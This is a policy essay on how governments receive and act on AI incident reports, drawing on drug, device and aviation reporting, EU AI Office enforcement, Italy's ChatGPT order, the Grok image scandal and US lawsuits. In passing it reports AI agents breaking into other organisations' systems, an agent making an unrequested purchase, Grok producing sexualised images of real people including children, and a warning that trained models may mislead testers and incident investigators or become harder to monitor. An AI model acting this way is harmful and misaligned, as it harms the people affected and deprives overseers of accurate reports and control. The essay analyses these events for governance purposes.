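In 1937 more than 100 people in the United States died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that its maker had sold without testing its safety. Congress responded the next year with a law requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recounts that in 1962 Congress also required manufacturers to tell the FDA about harmful reactions after a drug went on sale.

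Makers of medical devices have similar duties. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury to which its device may have contributed. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths as well. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily through the MedWatch programme. Filing a report is not an admission that the product caused the harm.

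The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, send 90% of the reports in the agency's central database. But the reports are often late. In a 2025 *BMJ* paper, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million device reports and found that manufacturers had sent 71% within 30 days. The rest were late or had missing or invalid dates.

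People mostly don't report problems when reporting is voluntary. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of drug reactions reported with the number researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. Doctors are busy, and they often can't tell whether the drug or the illness made a patient worse.

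| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Drug and device reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers, voluntarily | Manufacturers by law; doctors and patients voluntarily |
| Recipient | NASA, which can't punish them | The FDA, which can |
| Main reason to report | Limited immunity | Penalties for not reporting |
| Volume | About 40,000 a year on average | More than two million a year for devices alone |
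| Known gaps | Unknown for most kinds of mistake | Late reports by manufacturers; most drug reactions never reported |
| Public access | Reports without names | Most reports, without patients' names |

Neither system would be enough for AI. A legal duty works only if the company knows what happened, and in the pharmacy case the developer learned of the overdose only because a hospital doctor phoned. If doctors reported harmful chatbot answers as rarely as they report drug reactions, the developer would hear of about one case in 17.

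Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting anyone report other harms voluntarily. Their comparison of 11 existing systems includes an example of how legal protection can fit such a scheme. The FDA's drug and device programmes shield doctors who report voluntarily, but not the manufacturers that have to report.

### The case for near-miss reports

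The United crew's narrow escape could have warned TWA's pilots. AI laws mostly don't cover near misses like this one, or like the case of the father who noticed the wrong dose of fever syrup. Sidhu and colleagues cite a proposal to make companies report every incident and near miss, however minor.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best recent argument for reporting incidents before anyone gets hurt. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Yet even the limited, voluntary investigations that followed produced concrete lessons about making AI systems safer. GovAI adds that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, the companies themselves, victims and government testers, and infers that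 the reporting rules have important gaps.

That last inference is weaker than it looks, because California and New York keep incident reports secret. Even if every company had reported perfectly, the public would have learned of these events from other sources. The officials' statement is much better evidence of a gap.

Arnold and Llerena identify a circular problem in the state laws. A developer must report a model's deception only if it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but often nobody can tell whether it does without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. More generally, they would ask whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, as an unexpected ability to hack or the failure of an important safeguard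 would. A type of event could come off the list once it is well understood.

This is a sensible aim but a poor legal test, because companies would disagree about what is surprising. The rule for medical devices is easier to apply. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to report any fault likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A fourfold overdose of a child's medicine would qualify whether or not the father checks the bottle.

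The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, prefers to keep near misses out of formal reporting and share them through voluntary channels. It warns that confusing information sharing with incident reporting could produce schemes too broad to be useful. However, the Future of Life Institute (2025) says the existing agreement among four of the developers covers only risks to national security and public safety. That agreement probably wouldn't cover a search tool that confuses two syrups. The authority also wouldn't learn what companies share with each other unless one of them chose to tell it.

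### Floods of reports and the cost to small firms

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. If companies had to report every mistake of this kind, officials might miss the serious ones.

The number of reports could become unmanageable. A system that sends a billion replies a day, and gives unsafe help with self-harm as often as GPT-5.4 did, would produce 37,000 such replies daily. If an official needed 20 minutes for each, reading one day's reports of this one kind of failure at one company would take about 1,760 people a full working day.

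Companies could avoid most of the excess reports by reporting each fault once, with an estimate of how often it occurs. Severity tiers can reduce the number further. Under the proposal that Bloomberg Government describes, companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Gailmard and colleagues would also start with a narrow mandate and widen it as the authority gains experience. The following version keeps these tiers but applies the device rule to the most dangerous near misses.

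| Event | Duty | Form of report | Pharmacy case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death or serious injury | Mandatory | Full report on each event | The girl's overdose |
| Fault likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurs | Mandatory | One short notice per fault | The wrong dose the father noticed |
| Frequent, less serious errors | Mandatory for large developers | Quarterly rates | Wrong advice about storing medicines |
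| Anything else | Voluntary | Confidential report | An engineer's worry that the search tool confuses similar products |

This version is stricter than the voluntary approach in the second row. Voluntary near-miss reporting works in aviation because the sender gets immunity. A company has less reason to voluntarily report a fault that almost killed a child, especially if it has already fixed the fault and nobody outside the company knows.

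Small firms have more reason than large ones to complain about the cost of reporting. Suppose a full report takes 60 hours of staff time and a short notice takes two, at $100 an hour. A start-up with ten serious near misses a year would spend $60,000 on full reports but only $2,000 on notices. Either sum would be trivial for a large developer. Arnold and Llerena recommend asking for only a simple notice when a full report would get in the way of repairs, with details to follow later or if officials ask. They also favour regular summaries for less urgent events, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

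Governments can further reduce the cost of reporting by not asking for the same information repeatedly. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. If a company needs a lawyer to work out which requirement applies, reporting already costs more than it should.

### Reports as evidence in court

Companies fear that a report written to help others avoid an accident will be used against them in court. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in lawsuits. Some of those doctors might not follow through, but the fear seems real. It also leads some companies to keep fewer records so that opponents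 in a lawsuit have less to find.

A company's engineers know what went wrong, but its lawyers worry about the consequences of admitting it. Sean McGregor, who built the AI Incident Database, has seen this conflict delay the collection of incident data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) advises companies to begin by bringing their legal and engineering work together.

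A 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers a good compromise. Nobody can use a report filed under that law as evidence in court, or demand to see drafts that the company wrote solely to prepare it, but the law does not protect the underlying facts. If the same rules applied to the pharmacy's developer, the injured girl's parents could not use its report to the authority as evidence, but they could still demand the conversation log, the search query that dropped the word "concentrated", and the engineer's email warning about the search tool.

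Suppose a report would take $50,000 of staff time and add $500,000 to a company's expected losses in court. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so with a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine for staying silent is $200,000. The company would not report, because reporting would cost $550,000. If the law removed the added legal risk, reporting would cost only $50,000 and the company would report. Without that change, California would have to raise the fine to more than $2.75 million to get the same result.

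*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering companies either protection from liability or "good faith" credits with the regulator for disclosing near misses. Credits could reduce a company's fine if it reported promptly. They are safer than protection from liability, which could leave a person later injured by the same fault without compensation. Any credit should also have conditions like those in aviation, so that a company that had known about a fault for months could not earn a smaller fine by reporting it the day before a newspaper did.

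A report can be public and still be protected from use in court. An authority could publish serious incident reports after 90 days while barring their use as evidence. The reports would show lawyers where to look for other evidence, which would weaken the protection somewhat, but victims' families would at least know there was something to investigate. Near-miss reports could stay confidential, with only the lessons published, because near misses have no victims who need to know.

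### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, d in the inequality. Suppose 30 employees know about an unreported incident, and each has a 2% chance of telling the authority. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one tells would rise to about 79%. With a $1 million fine, a company could then expect to save money by reporting if doing so cost less than about $790,000, up from about $450,000 without the protection. Real colleagues don't decide independently, and if they all fear the same manager, the true figures could be much lower.

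*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, named whistleblower protection as a key means of finding out what AI companies do. SB 53, which followed three months later, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company is breaking the Act or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on what the company is doing about their concerns.

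The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who warned that the pharmacy's search tool confused similar products would not qualify, and a wrong dose of syrup is not a catastrophe as the Act defines it. California's general law protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking, but a badly designed search tool may not be illegal.

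*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds whistleblower protection in most of the frontier AI rules it compares, but not in New York's RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that SB 53 has this protection and the RAISE Act does not. New York's general labour law already protects workers who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety, so the omission matters less than it seems. EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

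Most of these protections cover only reports of a breach of the law or a grave danger, so they don't help an employee who wants to report an ordinary near miss. A confidential channel like the one in aviation would give that employee a way to report it. Cal OES, the California office that receives incident reports, already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially through the portal that developers use. Accepting near misses as well would require a small change to the website, although the office would need more staff to read the reports.

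### Beyond frontier models

These incentives work only on organisations the law covers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law covers too few. It defines frontier models by the resources used to train them, but an agent's danger also depends on how much it can do alone, where it works and which tools it has. A small model that can transfer a company's money may do more damage than a much larger one that only writes poems.

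Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, can't keep logs when the models run on other people's computers, so they may never learn of an incident. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. If a criminal released one, the model's developer might know only what the news reported.

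Agents are also spreading quickly. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Muse, an agent system that Meta released in September, soon had more than four million users.

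Matias and Zhang want reporting criteria to include autonomy, setting and tools, and want the duty to report to cover the whole supply chain. They think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend less burdensome filing and strong conflict-of-interest rules. They also warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading the people who test them or investigate incidents, and that no reliable method exists for limiting this. Investigators should therefore not treat an agent's own explanation as the main evidence.

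Their criteria would be harder to apply than a computing threshold, since there is no agreed unit of autonomy. The agent that bought the unwanted eggs had tools, access to money and some independence, but a purchase like that doesn't need a state investigation. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible threshold. This would cover a popular companion app built on a small model, but not a worm with a single user.

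A threshold based on harm avoids most of these difficulties. A rule could require any business that offers an AI system to the public to report a death or serious injury to which the system may have contributed, whatever model it uses. The pharmacy would then have to file its own report, much as a hospital does when a medical device kills a patient, and would have to tell the developer, if there was one.

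When someone runs an open model at home, no company may be able to report. Pesticide manufacturers have a similar problem, because they can't see what happens on each farm. Wei and Heim describe how reports about pesticides come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and poison control centres, and pass between state, federal and international bodies. Gailmard and colleagues recommend extending existing systems like these before building new ones for AI. For the girl with the fever, a poison control centre would only have to add a question about where the parent got the dose.

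## What regulators do with reports

Suppose the authority receives the pharmacy developer's first report on 20 November. An official has to decide how urgent it is, what to ask and whether to intervene. The table lists the possible steps and the powers that the EU AI Act gives the AI Office over general-purpose models.

| Step | What an official might do in the pharmacy case | AI Office's power |
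| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Check whether the chatbot still gives doses and who else uses the search tool | None needed |
| Questions | Ask for the logs and the engineer's email about similar products | Article 91 |
| Inspection | Put questions about the two syrups to the chatbot | Article 92 |
| Ordered correction | Require the developer to repair the search tool | Article 93 |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Have the developer switch off health answers, or the whole chatbot | Article 93 |
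| Fine | Penalise the developer if it broke the law | Article 101 |
| Lessons for others | Warn companies that use the same search tool | No specific duty |

The severity of an incident is, on its own, a poor guide to how urgently a regulator should act. The girl's overdose was serious, but on the first day the developer stopped the chatbot from giving doses. Suppose another company reports that its chatbot gives 50 people a day the wrong tax deadline, that each will pay a £100 penalty, and that the fault will take 60 days to fix. Quick action on that report could save people up to £300,000. The overdose report still needs same-day attention, because other pharmacies may use the same search tool without knowing about the fault.

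Under Article 73, a national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. The provider may still be looking for the cause when that deadline arrives. The authority must also tell the European Commission about the incident immediately, whether or not it acts. Article 55 sets no deadline for the AI Office to act on a report about a general-purpose model.

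### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Those 36 could finish about 25 investigations a year if each took five people 60 working days and they did no other work. That may be enough to cover the few companies with the most capable models, but not to investigate every death or injury in which a chatbot might have played a part.

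A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and national authorities share the work. For the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain uses of AI, the office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. ChatGPT is one of these. National authorities handle most systems that companies build on somebody else's model. But by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

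The office doesn't have to wait for a developer's report. It has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. These matter because a company that has misjudged or hidden an incident won't report it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. OpenAI also reported the break-in to the office.

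On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the companies, describes the letters in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", though the contents were more complex than the title suggests. Providers of the most capable models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

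Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent no safety questions to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

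A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to provide information is punishable in itself. The office can therefore punish a company for staying silent without proving that its model was dangerous.

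OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the requests on 9 October, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the matter as an investigation.

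In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission receives serious incident reports, yet it still had to ask how many incidents there had been four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The narrow definition of a serious incident is one likely reason.

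The pace is slow partly because the legal steps build on one another. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check a company's compliance if the company's answers were insufficient. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the office can require measures against such a risk. Before requiring them, it may open a dialogue with the company and accept binding commitments. By early December, the Commission had not made public any step beyond asking questions.

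In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. An evaluation of a model already on sale seems the right next step because, unlike a fine over the break-ins, it would avoid the dispute about whether the Act covers testing.

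In early September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September, without being ordered to, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster, Euractiv reported. The Commission's warning was not the only pressure on OpenAI, since independent researchers had just exposed the RubyGems incident and employees of AI companies were publicly raising concerns.

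### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI announced the leak but did not notify Italy's data protection authority, the Garante.

On 30 March the Garante nevertheless ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. In addition to citing the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it.

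In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted before it would lift the order. OpenAI published a clearer explanation of how it used personal data, gave people in Europe a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

These changes were improvements, and some reached people outside Italy, but they were the easy ones to make. A child could still lie about their age, and ChatGPT went on inventing facts about people because nobody knew how to stop it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and estimated that the ban cut their output by about half in the first two working days. Output then recovered, and they also found that more people were using tools to get around blocks.

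In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for, among other things, training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to notify the regulator of the leak. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, three years after the Garante's original order.

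The fine had no lasting effect, but its annulment didn't undo the changes OpenAI made in April 2023. The threat of losing the Italian market had led OpenAI to make those changes within a month so that it could return.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok replied publicly with edited pictures of real women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

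Anyone with an account could see this, so regulators did not need xAI to report it. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general began one on 14 January and sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. The Commission had already ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok.

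X first limited image generation on the network to paying users, which British ministers criticised as turning abuse into a premium service. On 14 January, four days after the first block, X said it would stop all users, including paying ones, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people so that they appear in revealing clothing. Nobody can tell which government or campaigner had the most effect, because so many were complaining at once. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added safeguards, and Indonesia restored it with conditions on 1 February.

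The repair was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in late January, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they told it that the people pictured had not consented. X had dealt best with Grok's public replies, which regulators could see. An authority would have needed to test Grok or demand logs to find out what it did in private conversations.

The main argument for slower investigations is that they can establish what the company knew, how many people it harmed and whether the safeguards work, while a block can force a company to change a feature within days. The scandal also led the EU to ban, in its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, AI systems that create sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the images appeared.

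### The American lawsuits

American states have no equivalent of the AI Office, so their attorneys general have gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

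SB 53 leaves out almost all of these harms, so the suits fill part of the gap, though only after people have been hurt.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California officials had said that the same break-in fell below SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. An incident can therefore be serious enough for the state to sue over even though the company did not have to report it, which is hard to defend.

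In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath, so the states may learn things that OpenAI would not have reported. But lawsuits are slow. California filed 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and a trial could be years away. If the parties settle, much of the evidence may stay secret.

### What each response fixed

| Response | How the authority learned of the problem | What changed | Time to the first change | What it left unsolved |
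| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | OpenAI's public notice and press reports | Privacy information, an objection form and an age question | 29 days from the order | False statements about people; children who lie about their age |
| Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks on Grok | Public posts | Limits on editing pictures of real people | 4 days from the first block | Images made in private conversations |
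| AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | A company report and public accounts | No ordered change made public | None by early December | Whether the Act covers testing |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Public disclosures and users' injuries | No ordered change yet | None by early December | Everything the courts have still to decide |

The two quick responses came from authorities that had no report from the developer, while the AI Office, which had one, has been slower. Those authorities could act without a report because the leak and the images were public. Reports are still useful for faults that outsiders can't see. Nobody outside the pharmacy's developer could have seen that its search tool dropped the word "concentrated", so public pressure would not have led to the right repair.

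Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia could also cut a company off from its customers at once and negotiate afterwards. That works well when the fault is obvious and people can do without the product for a month, but it would be a bad way to deal with a chatbot that hospitals rely on. A narrower order, such as switching off one feature until the company repairs it, would usually protect people just as quickly with less disruption. In the pharmacy case, the authority could have stopped the chatbot from answering questions about doses but still let parents ask about opening hours.

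### Why raw counts mislead

An authority with a few years of reports will want to know whether AI systems are getting safer, but it can't tell from the number of reports alone. Suppose a chatbot causes 10 recorded incidents in 1 million conversations one year and 30 in 10 million the next. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million to 3 per million.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that a raw count mixes together. They can be written as

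recorded incidents = E × h × r

where E is exposure (here, the number of conversations), h is the number of incidents per conversation, and r is the share of incidents that anyone records. The calculation above assumes that r stayed the same. If it changed, the same 10 and 30 reports could mean very different things.

| Share of incidents recorded | True number of incidents | True rate per million |
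| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% in both years | 100, then 300 | 100, then 30 |
| 10%, then 30% | 100, then 100 | 100, then 10 |
| 30%, then 5% | 33, then 600 | 33, then 60 |

In the second row, a new reporting law might have tripled the share of incidents that companies record. The number of reports tripled even though the system became ten times safer per conversation. In the third row, companies have learned to report a smaller share of incidents, so the incident rate seems to have fallen when it has almost doubled. An authority that judged its own success by a falling number of reports would be rewarding companies for not reporting incidents.

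Small counts can also change by chance. With 10 and then 30 incidents, the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are about 4.8 to 18.4 per million and 2.0 to 4.3 per million. These don't overlap, so the rate probably did fall. With one and then three incidents, the intervals would overlap too much to tell whether the rate had changed.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* applies this reasoning to chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Exposure is the number of conversations in which someone seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of these in which the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. No authority collects either figure, so the researchers estimated both from OpenAI's published data, user numbers and web traffic.

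| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Both changes matter to a regulator because the lower risk suggests that developers' safeguards were improving, even though more people were getting dangerous replies and may have needed help.

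The researchers sort such results into four categories. A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both growing, "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each faces more harm, and "receding" if both are falling. They classified self-harm as mitigating, but with a probability of only 58.6%. There was a 31.6% chance that the data could not support any category and a 9.8% chance that the problem was escalating.

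The totals are probably much too high. OpenAI measured how often its models gave a bad reply in conversations it had chosen for being difficult, and the researchers applied those percentages to all conversations about self-harm and to other companies' chatbots. The trend is more reliable than the totals, because a bias that is the same in both years cancels out.

Annual figures can also hide changes within a year. On the researchers' assumptions, the share of harmful replies averaged 33% over the year, but it was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. A regulator who saw only the annual figures might investigate a problem the developer had largely fixed, or miss a new one that began in November.

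News databases did much worse. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described groups of cases, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The OECD's monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

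The method works badly for deliberate attacks. Criminals don't disclose how many people they target, and most failed attempts go unreported, so there is no good figure for exposure. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams at all.

For ordinary chatbot harms, the missing figure is the number of conversations on a subject. Companies already have it, and an authority could require large developers to report it. The European reports also need to be collected in one place. The framework's researchers note that companies send them to different parts of the EU system, with no requirement to combine or publish them. If ten national authorities each receive one report about the same model, each might conclude that the incident was a one-off.

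### Which countries are ready to handle reports

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of advanced AI. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from China and Cambridge led the work. They graded each country on 22 indicators, four of which directly concern incidents, using public information up to 31 August 2026.

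| Indicator | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements | Approximate number out of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting and monitoring signs of risk | Two-thirds | 16 |
| Responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards | 40% | 10 |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Under 30% | 7 at most |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | A quarter | 6 |

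Reporting is the weakest of the four. More countries have arrangements for responding to incidents than for receiving reports of them, perhaps because their existing emergency services and cybersecurity teams can also deal with AI. But even an excellent team might never hear about the girl's overdose. The low figure for cross-border work matters because the same chatbot serves people in many countries. If a hospital in Lyon finds a dangerous fault, authorities elsewhere may have no regular way of learning about it.

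The comparison can't show whether any authority handles reports well. A country can score highly for a published procedure that nobody has ever used, and because the researchers relied on public information, one that handles reports competently but in secret might score badly. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income, so the shares probably overstate how well countries worldwide would score.

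Authorities could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports they received, how long they took to ask their first question, how many reports led to a repair, and how often they warned other companies. These figures would not reveal trade secrets or identify victims. For the pharmacy case, the most useful figure would be the number of days between the developer's report and a warning to everyone else who used the same search tool.
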